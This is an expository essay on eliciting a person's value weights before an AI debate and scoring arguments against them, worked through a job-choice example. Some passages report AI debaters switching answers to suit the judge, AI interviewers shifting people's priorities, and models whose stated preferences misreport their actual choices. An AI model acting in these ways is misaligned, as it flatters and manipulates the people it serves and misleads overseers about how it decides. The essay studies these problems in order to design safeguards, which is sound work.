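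When a range changes, recalculating the weights is safer than asking for them again. The calculation assumes that every extra £1,000 is worth the same to the person. Someone who needs £60,000 to live comfortably may care much less about the next £40,000, so the weight for pay should rise by less than the calculation gives. To check, the interviewer can ask which salary is halfway in value between the lowest and the highest. If the answer is £60,000 instead of the midpoint, £70,000, extra pay matters less to the person at higher salaries.

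### The pull towards equal weights

Now suppose the interviewer splits pay into two attributes, salary and pension. Their combined weight should still be 0.2, but in practice it often grows. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, ran one of the original experiments on this splitting bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, looked for it in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tried to prevent it with instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents gave a group of attributes a total weight that grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it.

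Some extra weight could be legitimate, since a separate line for the pension may remind people of something they had forgotten. But if such reminders were the main reason, the extra weight would depend on what the new lines said rather than grow in step with their number. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a better explanation, that people start with equal weights for every attribute and then don't adjust them enough.

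In the job example, equal weights would put Job A ahead by 10 points. If the person starts from equal weights and moves only three quarters of the way to their real ones, Job B still wins by 2 points. But if pay is split into salary and pension, the person starts with half of the total weight on pay. Moving three quarters of the way then leaves Job A ahead by half a point, assuming each job scores the same on both parts as it did on pay. This can happen unintentionally, since the interviewer may have split pay only because a longer list seemed more thorough.

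Pöyhönen points out that most of the early experiments reported average weights for large groups, and an average can show a bias that many of the individuals don't have. She found that splitting changed individuals' weights too, but sometimes lowered them. She thinks people mostly know the order of their priorities and choose numbers that look reasonable for that order. Since the weights must sum to 1, adding another reasonable-looking number then changes all of them.

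This would also explain why different methods give the same person different weights. Pöyhönen compared five of them and found that people tended to move in even steps from whatever number the method started with. In SMART, which starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points, someone might rate four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, which starts at 100, the same person might say 100, 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top attribute's weight is 0.50 in SMART and 0.29 in swing weighting. Using words instead of numbers doesn't help much, since people using the Analytic Hierarchy Process chose "strongly more important" almost as often when it stood for a ratio of 2.33 as when it stood for 5.

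*Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* found an even larger gap in diabetic patients' preferences about glucose monitors. With swing weighting, each of the seven attributes got between 12% and 17% of the weight, close to the 14% that an equal split would give. In the choice experiment, the most important attribute counted 14.9 times as much as the least important. Cost came first and precision second under both methods. The choice experiment may exaggerate the differences, since people who have to make many choices can fall back on one or two attributes. But the swing weights look suspiciously close to equal, and *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists equal weighting among the biases that are hard to correct.

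The weights people give in trade-off questions depend on which attribute the others are traded against. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people consider flats that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. The attribute of middle importance got an average weight of 0.27 when people traded everything against their most important attribute, and 0.33 when they traded everything against their least important one. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.66.

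Sun and colleagues recommend asking both ways and combining the answers, which gave the middle attribute 0.30. A compromise falls between the two answers whether or not either is accurate, so this isn't strong evidence that the combined weights are more accurate. Asking both ways is still useful because a large gap shows that the person doesn't have a firm answer. Sun and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the weights had correct values. Both SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the minor attributes and too little to the major ones. If this happens in the job example, a record made by swing weighting will understate how much the person cares about family time.

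### Asking the same person again

People don't always give the same answers to the same questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that were repeated in every session with the details in a different order. On the three repeated pairs that divided opinion, the 52 people in the larger study departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of them gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

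People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their estimated weights. On the three easy pairs, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's choices and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only about 7 points more than models from two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from estimating each model from only 60 choices, since even models of a simulated person who never wavered agreed on only 89% of pairs.

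In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The most stable participants came to rely more on the feature they already cared about most, while the least stable kept changing how much each feature counted. Keswani and colleagues note that people may rely on fewer features because they have worked out what they think, or just because they are tired. The choices alone don't show which, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to trust the earlier answers or the later ones.

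People also change their moral judgements on subjects other than kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others, then rated them again about a week later. On a typical dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating and 14% moved to the other side of the scale. Other tests of moral judgement show similar correlations between first and second answers.

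These studies retested verdicts, or weights estimated from verdicts, but none asked people to state their weights twice. A very small change in the weights can change the verdict on a close call, so stated weights might be steadier than the verdicts suggest. But the choice between Job A and Job B is also a close call, so even a small change in the weights could change it. It makes sense to elicit the weights twice before the debate, a few days apart. If family time gets 0.5 on Monday and 0.44 on Thursday, with no debater involved, a similar drop after the debate is poor evidence that a debater caused it.

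### Whether there are any weights to record

Some psychologists would say that these studies are trying to measure something that doesn't exist. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff are well known for arguing that people often have no preference about an unfamiliar choice until somebody asks, and construct one then. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, contrast this with the view that people already have preferences and discover them by thinking. If Slovic and Fischhoff's view holds for the choice between the two jobs, the person had no weight of 0.5 for family time until the interviewer asked for one, and the wording and the ranges helped produce it. A debater could then reasonably ask why a preference the interviewer helped construct should overrule one the debate helped construct.

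The challenge is serious, but it applies more to the exact numbers than to the priorities behind them. The person surely knew before the interview that they wanted more money and more time at home, and may well have known which they wanted more. They probably lacked an exact rate of exchange between the two, which is what a value weight is. This fits Pöyhönen's finding that people's numbers mostly express an order, and the kidney experiments, where people were almost perfectly consistent until the patients were nearly equal.

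The record can be a useful reference point even if the interview created some of the weights in it rather than measuring weights the person already had. This is because someone who constructs their weights calmly, with time to check what they imply and nobody trying to win, is in a better position than someone who constructs them while two skilled debaters compete for a verdict.

There is some evidence that early thought of this sort makes people harder to sway. Carlson and Bond had 68 students choose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one, with pictures of either dollar bills or clouds in the corners of the page. Among students who had read only general descriptions of the attributes, 46.7% chose the cheaper backpack if they saw dollar bills and 11.1% if they saw clouds. The dollar bills had no such effect on students who had first read a list of features that backpacks can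 have, such as different materials and thicknesses of padding. Three further experiments, including one where students made their own lists, gave similar results.

Carlson and Bond also describe an older study of high school seniors. Some thought about what they wanted from a college and made a practice choice before answering a survey. The preferences estimated from their answers were better predictors of where they applied a year later than the preferences estimated for students who hadn't prepared. So preparation can bring stated preferences closer to what people later do, which is hard to explain if people make up every answer on the spot.

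None of these students had to resist an argument. Clouds are irrelevant to choosing a backpack, but a speech about financial security might make a point the person should take seriously. The experiments support using a record to screen out irrelevant influences, but they don't show that an early preference is better than one a good argument has changed.

No interview is completely neutral, since somebody has to choose the ranges and the order of the questions. But the interviewer can make those choices before learning what the two jobs are. If the interviewer bases the pay range on salaries in the person's field rather than on the two offers, they can't deliberately set it to favour either job.

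### What to write down

Three numbers are not enough. A debate judge needs to know what the numbers refer to and how firm they are, and what to do when something comes up that nobody thought of. For the two jobs, a fuller record might look like this:

| Attribute | 0 means | 100 means | Weight and interval | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with family | Home after bedtime, most weekends at work | Home by four, weekends free | 0.5 (0.45 to 0.55) | The children are small | A partner working fewer hours |
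| Interest of the work | Routine all day | Work worth doing unpaid | 0.3 (0.25 to 0.35) | Boredom ended the last job | A satisfying project outside work |
| Pay | £40,000 | £60,000 | 0.2 (0.15 to 0.25) | The mortgage is affordable on £45,000 | A partner losing their job |

The intervals contain the weights the person would accept as a fair description of their priorities. They can come from repeated interviews or from asking the person how far each weight could move before it felt wrong. Pöyhönen describes a technique in which people give only intervals and narrow them until one option wins throughout. Here Job B wins everywhere inside the intervals, although its smallest lead is only 1 point. If the intervals were twice as wide, they would include weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which put Job A ahead by 4 points. The person's priorities would then not settle the question, and a judge who announced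 a winner from the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be treating those priorities as more precise than they were.

Reasons help the judge with cases that the attributes don't clearly cover. Suppose the judge learns during the debate that Job A has a generous pension. Whether the pension counts as pay depends on why the person wants money. It won't help with next year's mortgage payments, but it matters a lot to someone worried about old age. A judge who sees only the weight on pay would have to guess whether to count the pension.

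AI systems are poor at guessing such reasons from choices alone. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed nine language models a series of choices in which a user always preferred options that had both a particular value and a superficial feature, such as harm avoidance and formal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when one option had the value and the other had the feature. On average, they picked the option with the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Telling them to look for the underlying value helped, but not enough to reach 50%. The experiment suggests that a list of past choices is a bad substitute for written reasons, though it didn't test whether written reasons would solve the problem.

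The column on what would change each weight helps the person tell later whether a change of mind has a basis in their own thinking. If their partner loses their job, a higher weight for pay fits what they wrote down. If nothing has happened except a moving speech, they have reason to wait before trusting the new weight. The list will never be complete, so a reason that isn't on it can still be a good one. Separate rules cover when such a reason should change the record.

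The original answers are also worth keeping, along with their dates and the wording and order of the questions, so that the weights can be recalculated if someone discovers that an attribute was counted twice.

### Who should ask the questions

An interviewer can influence every entry in that table without saying anything false. They can split pay into two entries, suggest a narrow range or offer 100 as a starting number. An AI interviewer could do all of this across thousands of conversations, and it might also respond more warmly to some answers than to others. If it shifts the person's priorities before they are recorded, the procedure will protect the shifted priorities from correction.

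A conversation meant to find out someone's weights could easily change them, since the chatbots that Rahman, Sadek and Desai told to take no side still shifted people's priorities. Having another company's model, rather than the debating model, ask the questions would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but not any tendency that both models share.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, used AI interviewers on a larger scale. In their main experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget for AI safety. In one process, an AI agent interviewed each person and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents. In another, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote the policy itself. People's own views on the policy changed significantly in both. Each process involved more than an interview, so the questions may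 account for only part of the change, but anyone planning to use an AI interviewer can't assume that the interview won't affect people's views.

A fixed questionnaire, the obvious alternative, treats everyone the same, but nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding. Pöyhönen thinks the known biases are especially likely when people fill in weights on paper with no further discussion, and she wants a skilled analyst to question inconsistent answers. She also admits that nobody knows whether an analyst is enough to prevent the biases. The local residents in the lake study had training and still showed the splitting bias.

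A sensible compromise is to let software check the person's answers but not shape them. The person can write down, alone, the attributes and the meaning of 0 and 100, then answer swing questions in fixed wording. Software can do the arithmetic and point out contradictions, such as weights that imply a price of £5,000 for an improvement when the person said they would pay only £1,000. It should leave the person to decide which answer to change. If an AI system does conduct the interview, the record should include the full transcript, so that someone else can check whether the person's priorities were in their first answers or appeared only after the interviewer suggested them.

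## Scoring arguments against the record

Once the weights are on paper, the judge needs a way to turn what the debaters say into a result. The simplest rule takes the change an argument justifies in an option's attribute score and multiplies it by the recorded weight:

effect on the option's total = recorded weight × justified change in attribute score

Carenini and Moore, in *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, use nearly the same product to decide which facts about a house a computer adviser should mention. They multiply each attribute's weight by the difference between two options' scores on it, a measure they take from Klein. In the job example, family time gives Job B 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, while interest gives Job A 0.3 × 30 = 9 points and pay gives it 0.2 × 50 = 10. Job B therefore leads by 25 − 9 − 10 = 6 points.

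### One exchange, scored

Suppose the two debaters make two arguments each:

| Argument | Score that changes | Effect | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | | | 54 | 60 |
| For A: Job B puts staff on call every other weekend | B's family time, 80 to 60 | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | 54 | 50 |
| For B: the firm calls them in on only half of those weekends | B's family time, 60 to 70 | 0.5 × 10 = +5 | 54 | 55 |
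| For A: money worries wear families down | None | 0 | 54 | 55 |
| For B: £4,000 of Job A's salary is a bonus for good years | A's pay, 90 to 70 | 0.2 × −20 = −4 | 50 | 55 |

Job B wins by 5 points. The on-call weekends and the bonus each moved a score by 20 points, but the weekends counted two and a half times as much because family time has the larger weight. The reply about call-outs counted because it reversed half of the weekends' effect. If the debater for Job A brings up the weekends again, the score won't change because it already includes them.

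The rule gives no marks for how well a debater argues. Carro and colleagues found that such marks can be misleading. They had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare the arguments each debater wrote for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat generally rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant, although debaters won more often when arguing for what they believed. The debates had a different judge, which may explain part of the contrast.

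The hard part of the rule is deciding how much change an argument justifies. Scoring Job A on its guaranteed £54,000 lowers its score by 4 points. But if the firm paid the bonus in two of the last three years, average pay is about £56,700, and using that figure lowers the score by only 1.3 points. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Weighted totals are also less reliable here because the bonus is uncertain. Carenini and Moore (2001) point out in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring* that such totals describe most people's preferences reasonably well when outcomes are certain, but that a person's preferences must meet a much stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. For example, someone who worries about a variable salary may dislike it more than its average suggests.

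### When one argument defeats another

The weighted rule measures how an argument changes the totals, but it doesn't define when one argument defeats another. Argumentation theory has a formal account of this. Its standard model, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which.

Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* adds values to this model, because in a dispute about values one argument can attack another without defeating it. For example, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes this because they think enterprise deserves its reward. The arguments conflict, but neither person has to withdraw theirs, since each can admit that the other has a point and still think their own value matters more.

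A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

- **AR**, a set of arguments.
- **attacks**, a relation that lists which arguments attack which.
- **V**, a set of values.
- **val**, a function that gives the value each argument promotes or defends.
- **valpref**, the audience's preferences among the values.

Argument X defeats argument Y if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's. In symbols, defeats(X, Y) holds when attacks(X, Y) is true and valpref(val(Y), val(X)) is false. So an attack succeeds if both arguments appeal to the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

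Bench-Capon computes the accepted arguments as follows:

1. Accept every argument that no other argument defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Set all of these aside and repeat the first two steps on the rest, until none are left.

This procedure produces exactly one set of accepted arguments if the audience has ranked all the values and no arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle.

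Now take three arguments about the jobs:

- **(a)** Take Job A, because it pays £10,000 more.
- **(b)** Take Job B, because evenings are free.
- **(c)** Most of Job A's pay is commission that few of its staff earned last year.

Argument (a) appeals to pay and (b) to family time. They attack each other because the person can take only one job. Argument (c), which attacks (a), is a factual claim and promotes no value, so it isn't obvious where it belongs in a ranking of values. Bench-Capon holds that a factual argument should be able to defeat any argument it attacks, whatever value that argument appeals to, so he treats the fact as if it had the audience's preferred value.

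| Person's ranking | Accepted without (c) | Accepted with (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay above family time | a | b and c |
| Family time above pay | b | b and c |

The person's ranking would decide between the jobs without (c), but adding (c) leads to Job B even for someone who ranks pay first. For that person, the procedure accepts (c) because nothing defeats it, and (c) defeats (a). Since (a) was the only argument that could defeat (b), the procedure accepts (b) on its next pass. For someone who ranks family time first, nothing defeats (b) or (c), so the procedure accepts both on the first pass.

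### Conclusions that need no record

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if the procedure accepts it under every ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if the procedure accepts it under only some. Adding (c) makes (b) objectively acceptable. The debater for Job A then gains nothing by persuading the person that money matters more than they thought. The debater has to attack (c) instead, perhaps by showing that last year was unusual and that most staff earned their commission in the four years before. If the procedure accepts that reply, it rejects (c), and the outcome again depends on how the person ranks the values.

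The record matters only for conclusions that depend on what the person cares about, because the others follow from the facts alone. After a debate, the judge can rerun the procedure with the values in different orders. If the same job wins every time, the person knows that no argument about priorities could have changed the result.

A single fact can move a conclusion from one group to the other. In Bench-Capon's example, taken from moral philosophy, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin by accident and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. If Carla is also diabetic, Hal has endangered her, and under the framework he must compensate her whether the audience ranks life or property first. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need the insulin herself, whether he must compensate her depends on the ranking.

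A result that holds under "every ranking" also holds only for the arguments made so far. Suppose the debater for Job A adds argument (d), that the person should take Job A because the work is more interesting. The fact about commission doesn't affect this argument. Now (b) and (d) attack each other, and the outcome depends on whether the person ranks family time above interest. Job B still wins, but only because the person ranked family time higher in the record.

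Finding the winner under one recorded ranking is easy. Checking all possible rankings is harder, because three attributes can be ranked in only six ways but ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million, as Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*. No known method can quickly decide in every case whether an argument is accepted under every ranking.

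Rankings are a crude substitute for weights, though, because they ignore amounts. If family time ranks above pay, (b) would survive the attack from (a) even if Job B got the person home only ten minutes earlier. Rankings also don't let two lesser values combine to outweigh a greater one. Weights of 0.42 for family time, 0.33 for interest and 0.25 for pay keep the recorded order, but they put Job A ahead by 1.4 points because its advantages on interest and pay together outweigh Job B's advantage on family time.

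The framework also requires each argument to have a single value. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, make this assumption for simplicity. They also assume that everyone agrees which value each argument appeals to, and admit that people in real disputes often don't. In their example debate about banning diesel cars, the proposal to subsidize electric cars for artisans counts as an argument from social fairness, although it also involves money. "A bigger salary would pay for childcare" could count under pay or family time, and the debater for Job A would prefer to count it under family time.

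It therefore makes sense to use the framework to decide which factual claims survive attack, and then the weights to determine how much the surviving claims count. Suppose Job A guarantees only £20,000 and the rest is commission, so the judge gives it 0 for pay. Job B's lead is then 50 times the weight on family time, minus 30 times the weight on interest, plus 40 times the weight on pay. This is positive whenever family time matters at least as much as interest over the recorded ranges, so the person doesn't need to know whether family time should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.4.

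### Weights given as intervals

Most debates won't produce a fact as decisive as (c), so the exact weights will matter. The fuller record gives only intervals: 0.45 to 0.55 for family time, 0.25 to 0.35 for interest and 0.15 to 0.25 for pay. If f, i and p stand for the three weights, Job B's lead before the debate is 50f − 30i − 50p. To test whether any weights inside the intervals reverse the result, look for the ones that are best for Job A:

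1. Set every weight to its lower limit. The weights are then 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, which leaves 0.15 to hand out.
2. Give as much of this as possible to pay, where Job A has its biggest advantage. Pay reaches its upper limit of 0.25 after taking 0.10.
3. Give the remaining 0.05 to interest, where Job A has its next biggest advantage.

The weights are now 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and Job B leads by 1 point, its smallest lead anywhere inside the intervals.

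With more attributes, a computer can run the same test as a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest value of a weighted sum within fixed limits. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) applies it to a more general model of preferences. If the rival's largest possible lead is negative, the preference holds across the permitted region. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) instead checks the corners of that region, since a weighted sum always reaches its extremes there. In the job example, Job B leads at all six corners, by 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 11 points. If different corners give different winners, the algorithm reports that the preference cannot be determined, and a debate judge should be allowed to do the same.

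If the debate had stopped after the argument about on-call weekends, Job A would have led by 4 points with the recorded weights, but its win wouldn't have been secure because the two jobs tie at one corner of the region. After all four arguments, Job A is 40 points behind on family time and 30 ahead on both interest and pay. Since the weights sum to 1, Job B's lead is 70f − 30, which no longer depends on how the person divides the remaining weight between interest and pay. Inside the intervals, that lead is between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

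If there is time for one more interview question, it should therefore be about family time. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) gives groups a similar rule for choosing which weight to discuss next. The rule favours criteria with a wide range of possible weights and large differences between the options' scores.

The attribute scores can be uncertain too. If 65 is as reasonable a family-time score for Job B as 70, Job A can win by 0.75 points at the edge of the intervals. A judge who tests the weights but treats every score as exact will be too confident.

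### Who does the scoring

A formula can calculate totals, but a human or AI judge has to read the transcript and decide that the on-call weekends bring Job B's score down to 70. We can give the judge the record and ask for an overall verdict, or ask only for attribute scores and use the formula to calculate the totals.

The person knows things that no transcript contains, such as how losing a weekend affects their family. But their verdict may depend on things the record leaves out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 actual responses. People who prioritized an attribute favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but their stated priorities revealed little about the concrete features their ratings rewarded, such as length. A debate judge could likewise reward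 a speech for being long without realizing it.

Showing the person the record doesn't solve this. In the policy experiment by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, most people chose o3's policy even when they could see their own survey answers. A person who gives only attribute scores is better protected against a change of weights, but may still read each new fact as favouring the job that is already ahead.

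AI judges seem better suited to scoring attributes than to giving overall verdicts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of chatbot responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. The study excluded two models whose attribute judgements depended heavily on the order of the responses. Among the other 19, models that disagreed about which response was better still agreed 85.9% of the time about which had more of a given attribute. For example, they split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all found the same answer more specific. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall verdicts.

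The models also gave the attributes different weights, and telling them which attributes to consider didn't reliably correct this. Cao and colleagues point out that a written rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts. When they kept each model's attribute judgements but calculated the verdict with explicit weights, average agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a comparison limited to six attributes, explicit weights did better than a rubric for three of four models and about as well for the fourth.

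This is good evidence for letting a formula apply the weights, but it doesn't test a person's record, because Cao and colleagues estimated the weights from reference verdicts instead of asking anyone for them. The models also only had to pick which response had more of a given quality, which is easier than giving a score out of 100. And when they disagreed about the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Debaters will spend much of their time on questions of factual accuracy.

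An AI judge that receives the weights as numbers could still fail to use them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the trade-offs implied by models' choices predicted their later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. So an AI judge's assurance that it followed the record is weak evidence that it did. Changing the weights and checking whether the verdict changes as it should is a better test.

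The debaters' wording may also influence an AI judge. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which examines models as travel assistants, suggests that attributes with longer descriptions may have too much influence on the models' choices. If so, writing three paragraphs about pay and one about family time could have the same effect as changing the weights. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges' criteria shift from one pair of answers to the next. It also found that having the judge write one rubric per question and keep to it substantially reduces this problem.

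Describing a person to an AI system also does not make it judge as that person would. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debates, the AI judges were right more often than the humans but agreed with them only 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without the personal details. Higher accuracy is welcome on a factual claim, but a question about someone's own life has no right answer that would justify a judge in departing from their views.

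A formula applies the weights exactly, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But any mistake in the scores or weights carries through to the result, and the formula leaves out any consideration that the attributes don't cover. If the scale starts at £40,000 and Job A guarantees only £20,000, the formula will treat the job as if it paid £40,000.

It is probably best to divide the scoring between an AI judge and the person. The judge proposes a score for one attribute at a time and gives a written reason for each change. Before seeing the totals, the person corrects the scores they know more about, especially family time. The formula then calculates the result and tests it across the intervals. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can see which number to dispute, though the scores can still be biased.

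### Whether the debaters should see the record

Debaters who don't know what the person cares about may spend most of their time on things that hardly matter to them. With the person's weights, debaters could tailor their arguments, as Carenini and Moore's housing program did. For one user, the program opened with a house's location and called the house's quality good. For another, who gave quality more weight, it opened with the same house's quality and called it excellent.

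In Carenini and Moore's 2001 experiment, 30 people each made a shortlist of houses, and a program then offered each of them a new one. Ten people read an argument for the new house based on their own weights, ten read one based on equal weights, and ten read no argument. On average, people who read the tailored argument rated the new house 0.88 standard deviations above the average for their shortlist, compared with 0.33 for the equal-weights argument and 0.25 for no argument. The groups were small. *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (Carenini and Moore, 2006) describes the benefit of tailoring as only marginally confirmed, but reports that other researchers have since found further support for it.

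The program had picked each new house to suit the person, so making the argument more persuasive probably did little harm. A debater arguing for the worse job could use the same methods. Carenini and Moore note that their approach could also produce slanted arguments that exaggerate the supporting evidence and mention only weak objections or none. Even their balanced version follows a textbook rule of putting strong objections in the middle, where they have the least effect.

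The experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues found little harm from letting debaters see a profile of the judge. AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's background and beliefs, and 77.3% when they didn't. But those debates were about factual claims, where knowing the judge can help debaters explain the evidence better. On a question of values, debaters can also use that knowledge to make their side's advantages sound like what the person already cares about.

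The debaters can be shown only part of the record. They need the attributes and the meaning of 0 and 100, because otherwise they can't argue about the scores. The reasons and the list of what would change each weight are riskier to show. If the record lists a partner losing their job as something that would make pay matter more, the debater for Job A has a strong incentive to talk about redundancies in the partner's industry. The debater could also see from the intervals how small a shift would be enough.

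Whether to show the debaters the weights depends on who gives the verdict. If a formula calculates it, knowing the weights helps the debaters choose relevant facts without giving speeches about priorities any more influence, although they may also exaggerate about the attribute with the most weight. If the person gives an overall verdict, hiding the weights is safer, and with only three attributes the arguments lose little relevance. Both debaters should see the same information. Someone other than the debaters should assign their sides, since the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment often switched to the answer that seemed to suit the judge.

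People may still like arguments fitted to their values, even when those arguments favour the other option. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The fully matched adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The decision-only adviser recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value. The reasons-only adviser argued from the person's values for the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the reasons-only one 40% of the time, the fully matched one 31% and the decision-only one 29%.

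One of Park and colleagues' illustrations closely resembles the job example. A parent who cares most about the people close to them must choose between a promotion and time with their children. The reasons-only adviser recommends the promotion because the extra money is how the parent will care for the children in the long run. This is essentially the speech about financial security, which counts for nothing under the weighted rule. People may have liked such replies because they wanted a challenge on their own terms, which would be a good reason to let them hear one. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have chosen the reasons-only adviser because it recommended what they would have done anyway.

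The preference faded when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would say. The gap between the reasons-only and fully matched advisers moved 12.9 points towards the fully matched one, and no adviser was reliably ahead. People could also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message and 38% about whom to let act for them. The consulting and acting tasks were the same, so the difference in refusals between them probably reflects how much control people were giving up. The choices were hypothetical, and none of the advisers was a debate judge. But if people feel the same way about a verdict on their own job, many will accept help with the scoring and still want to make the decision themselves.

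## Evidence that settling criteria first reduces bias

Scoring arguments against recorded weights makes sense only if people judge better when they settle what matters before they hear the arguments. Hiring is a good place to look for evidence. An interviewer who already likes a candidate can decide that the candidate's strengths were what the job needed all along, and writing down the criteria first makes this harder.

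### Choosing a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested this by having each participant evaluate either a man or a woman applying to be a police chief, a job that people associate with men. Participants also rated how important various criteria were for the job, some before reading about the applicant and the rest afterwards. The woman fared worse than the man among participants who rated the criteria afterwards, but this discrimination disappeared among those who committed to the criteria first.

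The samples in this research were small, though, so a handful of unusual answers could have created or hidden a difference between the groups.

Uhlmann and Cohen attributed the bias to the evaluators' weights rather than their scores. In their experiments, the applicant's sex changed how much evaluators thought qualities such as toughness or skill in communicating mattered in a police chief, but not how they saw the applicant's qualities. If that's right, the evaluators acted like a debate judge who comes to favor Job A and then decides that pay was important after all.

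In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated parts of this research with a large sample. Few of the earlier findings replicated. Men slightly preferred the female applicant, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which criteria people favoured. People who considered themselves especially objective favoured criteria that helped the woman, the reverse of the 2005 result. Encouraging men to feel objective also made them rate the female applicant more favourably, whereas in the earlier research it had increased discrimination against women. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected men to discriminate against the woman.

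Two results partly matched the original pattern. Female evaluators showed some stereotype-based discrimination against women, but this disappeared in other analyses of the data. Men rated the female applicant less favourably after an exercise that threatened their self-image than after one that boosted it, although even after the threat they didn't prefer the male applicant.

Tierney and colleagues did not retest the effect of committing to criteria. They took their materials from the first 2005 experiment and from a 2007 experiment, while the commitment condition was in the third 2005 experiment. The claim that committing to criteria removes bias in hiring therefore still depends on that one small experiment. The replication doesn't contradict the claim, but it weakens it, because the bias that commitment was supposed to remove did not appear.

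Attitudes may have changed since 2005, or men who take part in research may have become wary of looking sexist. People who had done a similar study before, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, were more likely to favour the woman. If either explanation is right, commitment might still help where people change their criteria to suit a candidate. But the original bias may also have been a fluke, in which case the experiment provides no evidence about commitment.

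### Committing to a standard of evidence

Better evidence comes from an experiment on child care that Tierney and colleagues reanalysed in the same paper. Ebersole reported the experiment in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019). Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies that compared home care with day care. The studies either assigned children at random or statistically matched similar children. Before they learned the results, some participants had to say which method they considered more valid.

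Participants who hadn't committed to a method tended to reject a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs no longer predicted how people evaluated the studies. They also changed their beliefs about child care more. These results are evidence against the objection that recording weights makes a judge more stubborn. Committing to a standard made people less stubborn about the conclusion, presumably because they could no longer dismiss unwelcome evidence by changing the standard. A person who has recorded a weight of 0.5 for family time may likewise find it harder to dismiss the news about on-call weekends.

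In Ebersole's study, people who predicted their performance on a difficult set of anagrams before trying it were less accurate than people who reported their "predictions" afterwards. Those who predicted in advance also changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Without a prediction made in advance, people can adjust what they think they expected to fit what happened. Someone who has just heard a speech about financial security could do the same with their priorities, and a dated record of their earlier weights would let them see the change.

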